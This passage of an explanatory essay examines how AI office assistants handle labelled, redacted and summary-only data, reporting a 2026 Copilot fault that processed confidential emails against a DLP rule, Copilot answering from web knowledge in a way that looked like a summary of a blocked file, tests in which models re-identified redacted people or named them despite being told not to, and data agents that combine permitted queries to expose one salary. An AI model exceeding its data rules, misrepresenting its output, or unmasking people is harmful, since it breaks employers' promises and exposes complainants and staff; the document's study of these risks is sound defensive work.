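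The existing rule has other gaps. Microsoft says the rule covers emails sent since the start of 2025 but not calendar invitations, and that it cannot scan files that users upload into a prompt. Until spring 2026 it also missed labelled files stored on a laptop's disk, because the service behind Copilot looked up each label through the file's SharePoint or OneDrive address. The Office app now supplies the label, according to Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026).

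Microsoft says changes to a rule can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working* (Redmond, 2026) reports a much longer wait in a test of a newer kind of rule, which keeps Copilot from using external email. The label rule also requires a premium licence, so a company can pay for Copilot and still be unable to restrict it this way.

### Blocked files can still appear

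"Not processed" means that the assistant does not use an item's content, while "not shown" means that it does not reveal that the item exists. Microsoft's DLP rule ensures only that a blocked file is not processed, so Copilot may still cite the file and link to it.

Tony Redmond saw the same thing when he tested a related control. In Practical 365's *Blocking Access to File Content in Different Ways*, he writes that Copilot listed several documents on a sensitive topic, reported that they were protected, and linked to each one. Labels have never protected metadata (information about a file, such as its title). If they did, people could not search for their own protected files, and legal searches would miss them too. But a title containing "downsizing plan" reveals most of the secret, so Redmond advises keeping such words out of titles.

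Suppose the secretary had labelled the board paper, and the manufacturer had a DLP rule for that label. When Dana asked about Leeds, Copilot might have replied that it could not use the contents of "Northern site rationalisation" and given her the link. She could then have read the whole paper, because the access list still let her in. Barring the assistant is therefore a poor fix for oversharing, but it suits items like the price list, which Dana is supposed to read.

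Blocking the assistant can also produce a misleading answer. When Redmond asked Copilot for the main points of a protected document, it wrote "a general overview" from the model's own knowledge and a web search. None of the strategies it listed came from the document, but a hurried reader could easily have taken them for a summary. Clearer messages would help, and administrators can now link to their own guidance when a DLP rule blocks Copilot (Redmond, 2026, *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages*).

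### The setting that blocks content analysis

Microsoft has another control that is part of the label itself. The setting, BlockContentAnalysisServices, dates from mid-2024 and stops Office programs from sending a labelled file's content to Microsoft's online services for analysis, including Copilot. Administrators can set it only in PowerShell, not in the web portal where they normally edit labels. It applies wherever the label does, so they cannot limit it to one department or site.

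At first the setting blocked only some of the features that analyse content. Microsoft's *Connected experiences in Office* lists Translator, PowerPoint's design suggestions and automatic image descriptions among those blocked on Windows. In *Use sensitivity labels to block all connected experiences that analyze content* (2026), Microsoft announced that the setting would block all such features in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, including for labels that already used it. By October, Microsoft listed the change as launched on desktop computers, Macs, iPhones and Android devices. The list does not mention the web versions.

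The extension may block more than some administrators intended. Microsoft's full list of features that analyse content includes Read Aloud, which speaks a document's text. If the setting now covers the whole list, it has the same drawback for blind employees as a literal "eyes only" rule, although they may still have their device's own speech software. Bertram notes that the setting also turns off recommended labels and the tips that warn users when they are about to break a DLP rule, both of which help protect the file.

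Yet the setting does not reliably block Copilot. Bertram quotes Microsoft's warning that the content remains available to Copilot in Teams and in Copilot Chat. In Redmond's earlier tests, Copilot Chat could find such files but not summarise them, which is stricter than the warning implies. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026) likewise says Copilot can find the files but not extract their content. An administrator who needs to block Copilot Chat should add a DLP rule instead of relying on those results.

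### The fault of early 2026

For several weeks in early 2026, the DLP rule failed. On 3 February, Microsoft said in service advisory CW1226324 that Copilot Chat was "improperly summarizing email messages". Copilot was using emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders even when they had a confidential label and a DLP rule should have excluded them. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that other folders did not appear to be affected. Microsoft attributed the fault to a "code issue" and gave little further explanation. Microsoft had only recently extended the rule to email, between June and September 2025 according to itelio's *Restrict Microsoft 365 Copilot from processing emails with sensitivity labels* (2025).

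The Stack, a technology news site that saw Microsoft's log, reported that Microsoft identified the error and began deploying a fix within three hours of first logging it. A week later, Microsoft dated the problem back to 21 January. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros reports that customers first raised the problem that day, but The Stack could not tell whether the date marked the first reports or a software update that broke the rule. Either way, the fault was active for at least 13 days before the advisory.

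The advisory got little attention until the news site BleepingComputer reported on it two weeks later. On 18 February, Microsoft said it was contacting some of the affected users. A day later, it was still monitoring the rollout of the fix to the remaining systems, which it expected to finish by its next update, due on 24 February.

Redmond tested the rule after the fix had reached his organisation's systems. He sent an email labelled "Confidential" about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. That is how the rule should work, though the reply still confirms that a confidential email about Project Bunny exists. Redmond also wondered how Microsoft's testing had missed the fault, since checking a sent email is an obvious test.

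Microsoft told The Stack, "This did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see." It added that its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", but that Copilot should have excluded the protected content. The company did not answer The Stack's questions about whether sensitive information had leaked within or outside organisations.

### Whether Copilot broke a rule

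Microsoft's case is stronger here than it was for Dana's board paper, because the users had written the emails themselves. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) points out that the sent messages presumably included other people's earlier emails in each thread, but the user had received those too. If a confidentiality rule exists only to control who knows something, it is hard to find a breach here.

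But the DLP rule governed processing. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* argues that the organisation had not authorised the AI to use the emails, whatever the user's clearance. Redmond thought exposing a user's own drafts was arguably less serious, but concluded that "a policy is a policy". Under the formula above, the emails passed the first test but failed the second, and Copilot used them anyway.

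How much this matters depends on why the organisation had the rule. Suppose Dana emails the price list to her manager under the barred label, and Copilot later summarises the email from her Sent Items. Dana learns nothing new and no colleague sees the summary, but her employer has broken its promise to the supplier. If the employer had only wanted to hide the prices from other departments, the summary would have done no harm unless Dana passed it on.

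Copilot broke a rule, even if nobody saw anything they shouldn't have. Microsoft's claim that its data protection policies remained intact is true only in the sense that the rules were still in the settings.

### Microsoft's tests of its rivals

A DLP rule for Copilot does not cover all of Microsoft's own assistants. Microsoft says administrators cannot use such a rule to stop Channel Agent, its assistant for Teams channels, from summarising labelled files. Other companies' assistants can also reach SharePoint through connectors, which are programs that fetch files with the signed-in user's permissions.

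Microsoft compared Copilot with the business versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in tests dated 18 May 2026. The testers gave each product the same prompt, "Summarize" followed by a file's name and a link to it, and changed the protection on the file. For the EXTRACT test they instead opened a file in Excel and used each company's assistant there, where it had one that could read the file. The main results were:

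| Condition of the file | Copilot | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label with a DLP rule against Copilot | Blocked | Had access | Had access | Had access |
| Encrypting label, user may open the file | Had access | Did not decrypt | Did not decrypt | Did not decrypt |
| Encrypting label and a DLP rule against Copilot | Blocked | Did not decrypt | Did not decrypt | Decrypted a "content preview" |
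| Open in Excel, user lacks EXTRACT | Blocked | Summarised it | Not applicable | Summarised it |
| Site hidden by Restricted Content Discovery, no recent use | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Site limited to a group that excludes the user | No summary | No access | No access | Summary from search metadata |

Microsoft was testing its competitors, and its document recommends Copilot and describes rival connectors as a business risk for Microsoft as well as its customers. Microsoft does not report how often the testers repeated each prompt. The testers also gave every tool a direct link, so the results show only whether a tool could use a known file and give little evidence of how often such files would turn up in response to ordinary questions.

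Microsoft reports that the rival products did not "honor" the DLP rule, which the testers had configured to block Copilot. Nothing in the white paper suggests that those products had any way to receive the rule, so the result is less damaging to them than it sounds. It still matters to an organisation that thought its label meant "no AI".

The EXTRACT result is more damaging because that right belongs to the file and is not specific to Copilot. Once the file was opened in Excel, ChatGPT and Claude could read its text, although their companies' connectors had failed to decrypt protected files in SharePoint.

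Claude did not decrypt a file with an encrypting label, but it did decrypt a preview of one that also had a DLP rule against Copilot. These results are hard to reconcile, because an extra restriction should not have given Claude more access. The two files may have differed in some other way, or Claude may have behaved inconsistently.

The products were much more alike on restricted sites. None of the four found a file on a site hidden by Restricted Content Discovery unless the user had recently worked with the file. If the user had, all four could find it, though ChatGPT needed several prompts. An independent test in Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Using the Microsoft 365 Connector for Claude* (2026) supports part of this. Claude left out files from a hidden site because it relies on SharePoint's search, which had already excluded them.

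When the testers limited a site to a group, Claude told a user outside that group that the file existed and described it from search metadata. Claude gets its results through Microsoft's interfaces, so Microsoft's search presumably supplied that metadata, and fixing the leak may not be up to Anthropic alone.

None of the three rivals seems to have responded directly to the comparison, but two describe relevant controls. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says its connector retrieves data only during a query and does not cache file content. That limits how many copies exist, but does not show whether Claude obeys a label.

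In October 2025, Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *ChatGPT Enterprise Connects to SharePoint Online* (2025) found no explanation of how ChatGPT handled labelled files. OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT* now refers to "sensitivity-label exclusions" and a list of approved sites, which OpenAI enforces itself. An organisation that uses both assistants would therefore have to set its rules twice.

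Purview, the Microsoft service where administrators manage labels and data loss prevention (DLP) rules, does not yet offer one place to do this. Microsoft lists auditing as supported for ChatGPT Enterprise, but not sensitivity labels or DLP. In *Extending Purview Into Enterprise Claude and Enterprise ChatGPT*, calebamcdowell writes that the connector linking Purview to such products records activity but does not block it.

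### What a label can promise

Any program can read a sensitivity label, but the label has an effect only if the program is built to enforce it. In the formula, B(a) is a separate set of labels for each assistant. An organisation can choose which labels belong in the set, but only the assistant's maker can build the check for them. A label with a DLP rule for Copilot is therefore meant to stop Copilot from using the content, but this depends on Microsoft's code, as the 2026 fault showed.

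Encryption can give stronger protection, because an assistant that cannot decrypt a file has no text to process. In Microsoft's tests, it stopped ChatGPT and Gemini where the DLP rule had not. Double Key Encryption goes further. The organisation holds one of the two keys, so Microsoft cannot decrypt the file alone, and Copilot does not work even when a user has the file open. But the organisation must run its own key service. Any encryption must also let the permitted person read the file, and other software on that person's computer may then be able to read it too.

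Dana's employer could label the price list, encrypt it while giving the purchasing team the EXTRACT right, and set a DLP rule that blocks Copilot from processing it. Dana could then still copy her figures. But if she opened the list in Excel with a ChatGPT or Claude add-in, the add-in could probably summarise it. To keep its promise that no AI will process the list, the employer would also have to block those add-ins and stop staff from uploading the file elsewhere. If it cannot do that, it should make the supplier a narrower promise, for example that it has blocked the assistants it provides from using the list and has tested the block.

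## Redacted: what the remaining text still reveals

Redaction withholds part of a document from both Dana and the assistant, whereas a DLP rule can bar the assistant from a price list that Dana may read. In Dana's investigation report, black bars cover the names of the complainant and the witnesses but leave the rest legible.

People redact a complainant's name to protect the complainant, but a reader may still be able to work out who it is from the remaining text, even when the name has been completely removed.

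Some redactions cover text without removing it. *Story Beyond the Eye* (Bland, Iyer and Levchenko, 2022) examined 11 tools for redacting PDF files and found that two of them drew a black box but left the text underneath, where anyone could copy it. The researchers also found more than 6,000 redactions with this fault in public documents. An assistant that reads the text stored in a PDF, rather than the picture of the page, could quote the covered words with no sign that anyone had meant to hide them. The rest of this section is about redactions that do remove the text.

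### Measuring what a reader learns

Leakage is how much a text changes a reader's probabilities. Suppose Dana has heard that the complaint came from transport planning, a department of 16 people. Before she opens the report, each of them has a 6.25% chance of being the complainant. She then reads that the complainant approves drivers' overtime, which only four of the 16 do, so each of those four now has a 25% chance.

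Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If person i has probability pᵢ, the uncertainty is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

When n people are equally likely, this comes to log₂ n, so for Dana:

- before reading: log₂ 16 = 4 bits
- after reading: log₂ 4 = 2 bits
- leakage: 4 − 2 = 2 bits

Each bit of leaked information halves the number of candidates, and two more bits would identify the complainant. Those last two bits count the same as the first two in the formula, but they matter more to the complainant because they narrow four suspects to one. An organisation should therefore check how many candidates remain as well as how much information has leaked.

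Leakage also depends on what else the reader knows. If the report says the complainant gave a statement on 12 March, a colleague who remembers that two of the four were on leave that day can narrow the candidates to two. Dana doesn't remember who was on leave, but her assistant can find out by searching the department's calendar. A redactor who assumed the reader would have only the report could have judged the leakage correctly for that reader but greatly underestimated it for Dana.

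### Clues around a black bar

Some clues are in the sentence around the redaction. "She" rules out the men on a list of possible names, and "an" before a gap means that the hidden word starts with a vowel sound. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) describes RedactBuster, a model that uses the surrounding sentence to identify what kind of item a redaction hides.

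The length of a redaction bar can also help identify the word beneath it. In 2004, the US government released an intelligence memo about Osama bin Laden with some words blacked out. According to the blog Some Bits, David Naccache and Claire Whelan worked out the width of one missing word and found 1,530 words that would fit. They used context to cut the list to seven, then settled on "Egyptian". If all 1,530 words were equally likely at the start, context alone provided log₂(1,530 ÷ 7), or about 7.8 bits of information.

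Bland and colleagues showed that a modern PDF can reveal more about a redacted word than its width. In Times New Roman, "martian", "templar" and "mineral" are equally wide, so a reader cannot tell them apart by width. But the exact positions of the letters that remain visible can depend on the covered text. A typical PDF made in Microsoft Word leaked about 13 bits about a covered surname, enough to pick out one person among roughly 8,000. Dana's employer has only 5,000 staff. Turning the page into an image reduced the leak but did not remove it.

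For a first name and surname drawn from a voter register, the leak reached 15.9 of 19.6 bits, and a guess would be right 38% of the time. A figure in bits can make a redaction look safer than it is. The remaining 3.7 bits correspond to about 13 equally likely names, which would give a guesser only an 8% chance. The real chance is higher, presumably because some names are much more common than others and some fit a gap that few other names fit.

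An assistant answering an ordinary question is unlikely to measure the gaps left by redaction, but a language model can suggest names that might fit them. In a comment on Schneier on Security's *Using LLMs to Unredact Text* (2024), Maxwell Bland wrote that a model had done this for his team, in effect automating a web search. He warned that a badly chosen prompt could introduce confirmation bias into the model's guesses.

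Other documents can fill gaps too, and the black bars may show where to look. Nautilus' *A Computer Program That Hacks Language Exposes US Secrets* describes how researchers analysed declassified diplomatic cables and noticed that the word "Boulder" tended to appear in those with redactions. It led them to Operation Boulder, a little-known programme under President Nixon to monitor visa applicants with Arabic names. (Documents with no redactions at all can also add up to a secret, which is a separate problem.)

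Sometimes the other document is a second copy. American agencies often redact the same record differently because they disagree about what is sensitive. History Lab's *How The Declassification Engine Caught America's Most Redacted* reports that a program compared such copies and found more than five thousand examples of text hidden in one version and legible in another. At Dana's company, the personnel office might cover names but leave job titles, while the lawyers cover job titles but leave initials. An assistant that can open both copies could then match the initials to the title.

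### Klein's warning about declassified records

Governments publish redacted records knowing that hostile intelligence services will study them. In *AI and Declassification* (2024), Adam Klein argued that language models could help those services learn far more from the records. Klein formerly chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US body that oversees intelligence agencies.

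The argument is that language models predict text from its context, and a redaction is missing text with plenty of context around it. Rival states already hold many American documents, including leaks, stolen files and earlier releases, and could train a model on them. They have few analysts who know the subject, but a model could go through every release and suggest what each redaction hides. Most of the suggestions might be wrong. The analysts would discard those and follow up the promising ones, and even a few successes would make the effort worthwhile. A government cannot take a release back, so today's redactions also have to withstand later models.

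Klein offered no measurements, and his argument is stronger for some secrets than for others. A model is unlikely to guess a code name that appears nowhere else, but it has a much better chance when the answer comes from a short list, such as the countries whose intelligence services might have passed on a warning.

His main practical remedy is to replace redacted text with a bracketed description, as two Canadian oversight bodies already do. A Canadian report might refer to an agency's participation in "[*specific activity*]" where an American one would have a black box. Readers can't infer the length of the original text from the length of the description.

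But brackets hide only the width of a name. Writing "[*the complainant*]" in Dana's report would not remove the 2 bits she learned from the line about drivers' overtime. To remove those, the author would have to bracket the duty as well, perhaps as "[*a task in the department*]". All 16 people would then be candidates again, but a reader could no longer tell that the complainant had authority over other people's pay, which may matter for judging the complaint.

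Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) measured this trade-off in *RedacBench*. They took 514 emails and essays, many of them from the Enron Corporation and from Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state, and listed 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from them. Language models then redacted each text under a written policy, and another model judged which facts a reader could still infer. Masking words removed only 36–52% of the sensitive facts and kept 73–85% of the harmless ones. The most protective rewriting removed 80.9% of the sensitive facts but kept only 37.6% of the harmless ones. In general, methods that removed more of the sensitive facts also removed more of the harmless ones. The models chose what to mask, so a careful person might do better.

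Brackets also reduce public trust. A reader of a black-box redaction sees the original page and can tell how much of it the government has hidden. That information helps citizens as well as spies, and brackets hide it from both. Klein therefore wants the court or committee that wrote a document to write the brackets too, while the agency that reviews it only confirms that they are safe to publish. At Dana's company, the investigator would write them rather than the head of transport planning. The method suits only new documents, because a rewritten historical record is no longer the original. Klein also considered releasing summaries in place of documents, but expected the public to trust them even less.

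AI may reduce what governments release in another way. In *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents*, Dent (2026) reports that officials intend to use AI to help redact records requested under the Freedom of Information Act, and that they might withhold even more as a result.

### Tests on court records

Courts in many countries publish rulings without the names of the people involved, which makes the rulings a good test of redaction. Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk?*, worked with Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, which knows the names and could check the answers. Their models identified one person from 7,673 rulings. They tested GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, on only 50 of these rulings, and it declined to guess.

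The researchers then took seven rulings in which they had identified the person themselves, and let the models search a collection that included relevant news articles. GPT-4 now identified the person in five of them, though it gave the full name in only one. Without the search, it had lacked the kind of background information that an AI office assistant looks up.

Two later studies varied the background information available to the model. One, *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025), gave a small language model 127 redacted judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and a database to search. With legal summaries and reports in the database, the model restored about 15% of the hidden items exactly. That figure may be too high, because the database also held AI-written articles summarising the same cases. When the researchers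 added the original judgments, the share rose to 57%. For names and other direct identifiers, it rose from 7% to 82%.

Recovering a redacted date or town does not by itself identify the person. In *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) had a program rank the 127 possible names for each judgment. The right name was in the top ten for 28% of judgments when the gaps were left empty, and for about a third when a model had filled them using general background. Ten names picked at random would include the right one 8% of the time. Charpentier and Lison concluded that the risk of identification is fairly small unless the attacker has the original document or a short list of candidates.

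An outside attacker seldom has a list of possible names or the unredacted report, but an employee may have both. The staff directory gives Dana a list of 16 people, and the unredacted report may be on a project site that is open to everyone, like the board paper. If so, the assistant wouldn't need to infer anything.

Redaction has also held up well in testing. In *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered fewer than 10% of the words a redaction system had removed. However, that model dates from 2024 and was given only the redacted document. The test also counted recovered words, but a reader can recognise a colleague without recovering any.

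### Tests on interviews and online profiles

Experiments on anonymous writing have moved quickly from guessing a writer's traits to finding the writer's name. Nyffenegger and colleagues recount that Staab and colleagues (2023) used language models to infer details such as age, gender and location from Reddit comments, but did not extract names. By 2026, models could search the web for a person who matched the details.

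In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, looked at the 125 interviews with scientists, 24 of which mentioned published work. A model with web search linked six of those to specific publications. Each took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Some were theses, whose single author must be the interviewee. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release and described its redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

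Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify 33 of the scientists and judged that their system had succeeded with nine. They also tested it on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. After they removed the links and other direct identifiers, the system named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1–4 per user. People who link to their real names are easier to find than people who hide them, so the success rate would be lower for most anonymous accounts. Lermen and colleagues say the models use the same clues as a skilled investigator would, but much more cheaply. They conclude that "practical obscurity", the phrase the Supreme Court used about rap sheets, no longer protects people who write under pseudonyms.

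With real interviews, nobody outside the publisher can be sure which matches are right. So in *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people whose names they knew. The best of 15 model set-ups identified the subject in about 48% of them. This rate can't be applied to ordinary people, because the subjects had all advertised themselves online. When Wen and Li searched all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they found 43 matches (3.4%) that they considered verified.

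They also tested several defences on 143 of the artificial interviews, all of which at least one set-up had already identified. The average success rates across 12 set-ups were:

| Defence | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Names masked | 62.0% |
| Names masked and text paraphrased | 45.9% |
| Identifying passages removed | 35.1% |
| Identifying details replaced with false ones | 34.2% |
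| Model told not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

Masking names, the usual form of redaction, did little to hide who the subjects were. In 85.3% of the masked interviews, at least one set-up still identified the subject, because ordinary phrases, such as a job combined with a project and a time period, were enough. Telling the model not to identify anyone appeared to work best, but in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found the right one in its search results, and many answers described the person in detail.

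None of these experiments used a company's internal files. The closest evidence is Wen and Li's finding that the models named the right person in 91% of cases once that person appeared in a search result. Finding the person was the hard part, and office assistants are built to find things in company files.

### Whether a guess is a disclosure

Dana's employer could answer that it has disclosed nothing, because Dana has only a guess. With four equally likely candidates, she would be wrong three times out of four. She cannot cite the guess as evidence, and the complainant can deny it.

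The redaction would be enough if the employer only had to avoid confirming a name, but it is meant to protect someone from retaliation, which requires no proof. A manager who has narrowed the list to four people could give all of them worse shifts.

Models can also indicate, to some extent, which of their guesses to trust. In Wen and Li's main test, the six strongest set-ups were right about 18–45% of all the names they proposed, but 89–97% of those they marked as high-confidence. Other models' confidence labels were less reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 44% of the time when it marked its confidence as "high", compared with 97% for "very high". A user who sees a single answer can't tell how reliable its label is.

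The effort of checking guesses used to protect people as well. Li read whole interviews and papers to check seven matches that the model had rated "very high", and rejected one. An outsider with thousands of guesses could not do that for all of them, though Klein's analysts would need to check only the few that looked valuable. Inside a company, checking may take a minute, because employees can open the calendar and the staff list.

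Wrong guesses also do harm. After an immigration officer shot a woman in Minneapolis in January 2026, people used AI to "unmask" the officer's covered face. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that the picture circulated with a name, and that at least two unrelated men with that name became targets of public anger. One owned a gun shop in Missouri, according to Tuquero's *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (2026). Image tools can invent a clear face without evidence, and a language model can do the same with a name. When Wen and Li's models had the right person in the search results but settled on another answer, they named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time.

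Even a correct name can lead people to a false conclusion. In February 2026, Congressman Ro Khanna read out six names that the Justice Department had blacked out in the Epstein files. He did not accuse the men of specific crimes. The department's second-in-command says in CBS News' *Rep. Khanna names 6 men he says were redacted from Epstein files* that some of them were "completely random people" chosen years earlier for an FBI lineup. No AI was involved, but readers tend to assume that a hidden name belongs to someone important, and an assistant that fills in the name may encourage that assumption.

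Planting false details did well in Wen and Li's test, but they point out that sending an attacker to an unrelated person shifts the harm instead of removing it. An investigation report with invented facts would also be of little use.

The investigator can test for this problem before releasing the report. Klein recommends that agencies test redacted documents against language models, and Nyffenegger and colleagues urge courts to do so regularly. At Dana's company, the investigator could ask the assistant who complained, from an account with an ordinary reader's permissions. If it names one of the four, the report needs more editing, whether or not the name is right. If it names nobody, the investigator should still repeat the test from time to time, because a holiday rota saved next month could supply the missing clue.

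## Summary-only: when a fixed digest becomes a place to ask questions

A redacted report still shows Dana most of the original page, but summary-only access lets her see only totals, averages or a written digest, not the records behind them. She has summary-only access to her colleagues' pay, because she can read the page of average salaries but cannot open the payroll file.

Databases have offered the same arrangement for decades. InformIT's *Computer Security and Statistical Databases* describes systems in which some users may read selected records and others may get only statistics, such as counts and averages. Denning and Schlorer write in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that the aim is to inform people about groups while protecting the individuals in them. They warn that this is difficult because even innocuous statistics contain "small vestiges" of the data.

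Someone in the payroll office chose the figures for Dana's page and wrote it. That person could compare the figures before publishing and leave out a team of two. If an assistant answers questions about pay instead, nobody can review all the answers in advance. Dana may ask for the average by team, then by grade, then by year of joining, and no one has considered what those answers reveal together.

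Copilot would not normally give her such answers, because it works with her permissions and she has none for the payroll file. But an organisation can build an assistant that reads the records through its own account. This is common among data agents, which turn plain-language questions into database queries. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Data Agents Under Attack* that many deployments use one shared account, which can read far more than most users are allowed to, so the database cannot distinguish between them. An employer that sets up a summary-only assistant deliberately gives it more access than its users have, so the safety of the payroll records depends on what the assistant reveals in its answers.

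### One salary from two averages

Suppose the March page lists average pay of 61,000 for the ten people in packaging design. One of them, Martin, leaves, and nobody else's pay changes. The April page lists an average of 60,000 for the remaining nine.

- Total in March: 10 × 61,000 = 610,000
- Total in April: 9 × 60,000 = 540,000
- Martin's salary: 610,000 − 540,000 = 70,000

In general, if n people average A and the n − 1 who stay average B, the leaver earned nA − (n − 1)B.

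So a carefully written page can also leak once there are two versions of it. The payroll office could prevent this by waiting to update a team's figure until several people have joined or left. With an assistant that reads the payroll file, Dana would not need a resignation, because she could ask for the team's average and then for the average without its manager.

A common safeguard is a minimum group size, such as refusing to give averages for fewer than five people. It doesn't protect Martin, because groups of ten and nine both pass. The rule limits the size of each group, but someone can still work out his salary from the difference between the two groups' totals. This works however large the groups are, as long as he is the only difference between them.

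Rounding gives more protection. If the page gave averages to the nearest thousand, Dana could conclude only that Martin earned between 60,500 and 79,500. But an assistant that answers further questions about overlapping groups may let her narrow that range.

### Trackers

*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed how poorly minimum group sizes protect individual records. In its example, a database holds the salaries of 12 people at an invented university and answers questions only about groups of two to ten people. Without the upper limit, anyone could subtract the total for eleven people from the total for everyone to get the remaining person's salary. Dodd is the only female computer science professor, so the system refuses to give a total for that group.

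The questioner asks for two permitted totals instead. The five women earn $90,000 together, and the four women who are not computer science professors earn $75,000. Dodd therefore earns $15,000. The group of four is what Denning and colleagues call an individual tracker. If the characteristics A and B together identify one person, the tracker T is everyone with A but not B, and for any total q:

q(A and B) = q(A) − q(T)

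A questioner needs a new individual tracker for each person. A general tracker works for everyone in the database. With n records and a minimum group size of k, it is any group that has between 2k and n − 2k members. Here that means between four and eight, so the seven men will do. The questioner asks for four totals:

- men: $104,000
- women: $90,000
- men and female computer science professors: $119,000
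- women and female computer science professors: $90,000

The total payroll for men and women is $194,000. The two groups that mention professors together count Dodd twice and everyone else once, so her salary is $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000 = $15,000. The other people are included only to make the groups large enough for the system to answer.

Trackers are also easy to find. Denning and colleagues cite a result that, under a simplifying assumption about the data, often more than 99% of possible groups are trackers. Raising the minimum group size would rule out general trackers only once it exceeded a quarter of the database. At Dana's company of 5,000 people, that would mean refusing every average for fewer than 1,251 people, and hardly any team is that large. Even then, individual trackers would usually remain.

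The system is weak because it judges each question separately. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton observed in *Secure Databases* (1979) that even access controls that track where information came from "have no notion of a history of information already given out". A system could keep such a history and refuse any question that completes a subtraction. But Dana and a colleague could each ask half of the questions and combine the answers, so the history would have to cover everyone who might share answers.

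Current products still have this problem. Wang and colleagues tested six data agents, including commercial services from Databricks and Google. They looked for eight kinds of weakness, one of which was a failure to control what permitted answers reveal in combination, and found each kind in at least three of the six agents. In one of their examples, a user asks for the total tax paid in all regions and then for the total without the North, which has only one taxpayer, so the difference is what that taxpayer paid. They also describe a version in which the user makes one broad request and the agent plans and combines the permitted queries itself, so the user doesn't need to know what a tracker is.

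### How wrong the answers must be

Dinur and Nissim (2003) proved in *Revealing information while preserving privacy* that a system can't protect private data by making its answers slightly wrong if people can ask unlimited questions.

Suppose the payroll file records whether each of n employees received a bonus. The system returns the number of recipients in any chosen group, with an error of at most E. Someone with the counts for every possible group could look for a list of yeses and noes that fits them all to within E.

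Any list that fits the system's answers must be nearly right. For the employees who got a bonus but whom the list marks "no", the list gives a bonus count of zero, and the true count is the size of the group. The system's answer is within E of both, so the group has at most 2E members. By the same reasoning, the list wrongly marks at most 2E people "yes", so it is wrong about at most 4E people in total. With 5,000 employees and errors of up to 50, it would be right about at least 4,800 of them.

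Nobody could ask about all 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible groups, but Dinur and Nissim also proved a more practical version. If the errors grow more slowly than √n, a manageable number of questions (polynomial in n) is enough to recover almost the whole database. For 5,000 employees, √n is about 71, but this is only a rough guide because the theorem describes what happens as databases grow and sets no exact threshold for a particular company.

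The theorem does not apply if the errors are larger or the questions are few. Later work showed that a system can give useful answers with much smaller errors if it limits the number of questions.

### Differential privacy and its budget

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, turned this trade-off into a definition, now known as differential privacy. It applies to the whole transcript of questions and answers. Take any two databases x and x′ that differ in one person's record, and let T(x) be the transcript that results from x. The system must add random noise so that, for every possible transcript t:

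|ln(Pr[T(x) = t] / Pr[T(x′) = t])| ≤ ε

Changing Martin's record can change the probability of any transcript by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 10% if ε is 0.1. This limit holds regardless of what the reader already knows, unlike the number of bits Dana learned from the redacted report.

The definition allows people to learn facts about groups. If Dana learns that packaging designers earn about 60,000, she has a better idea of what Martin earned. This is allowed because she would have learned nearly the same thing if his record had been different.

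The amount of noise a system needs to add depends on the question's sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the answer. Suppose no salary exceeds 200,000 and the number of people in each group is public. One record can then change the average for a team of ten by up to 20,000, but the average for a company of 5,000 by only 40. With the method of Dwork and colleagues and ε set at 1, the published average would be off by 20,000 on average for the team and by 40 for the company. Dana's estimate of Martin's salary by subtraction would be off by about 300,000 on average. That would protect Martin very well, but it would also make the team's average useless to everyone else.

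Each answer also uses up some of a privacy budget. If each answer has an ε of 0.1 and the payroll office allows a total of 1, the system must stop after ten answers. The budget has to cover everyone who might share answers, so Dana and a few colleagues could use it up in a morning. The office cannot simply reset it the next day, because they still have the earlier answers. A fixed budget suits a census better than an assistant that staff use all day.

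NIST, the US standards agency, says that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used differential privacy successfully, but that a lack of standards makes vendors' promises hard to judge. It published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to address this problem.

### Why a budget suits numbers better than text

One person can change a headcount by at most one, and the system's designers know this in advance. One person's effect on a written digest has no such limit. A single sick note could add the sentence "The team lost its most senior designer to long-term illness", and nobody can obscure a sentence by adding a small random amount to it, as they can with a count. It is also unclear what counts as one person's record when an email concerns six people and each of them appears in hundreds of other emails.

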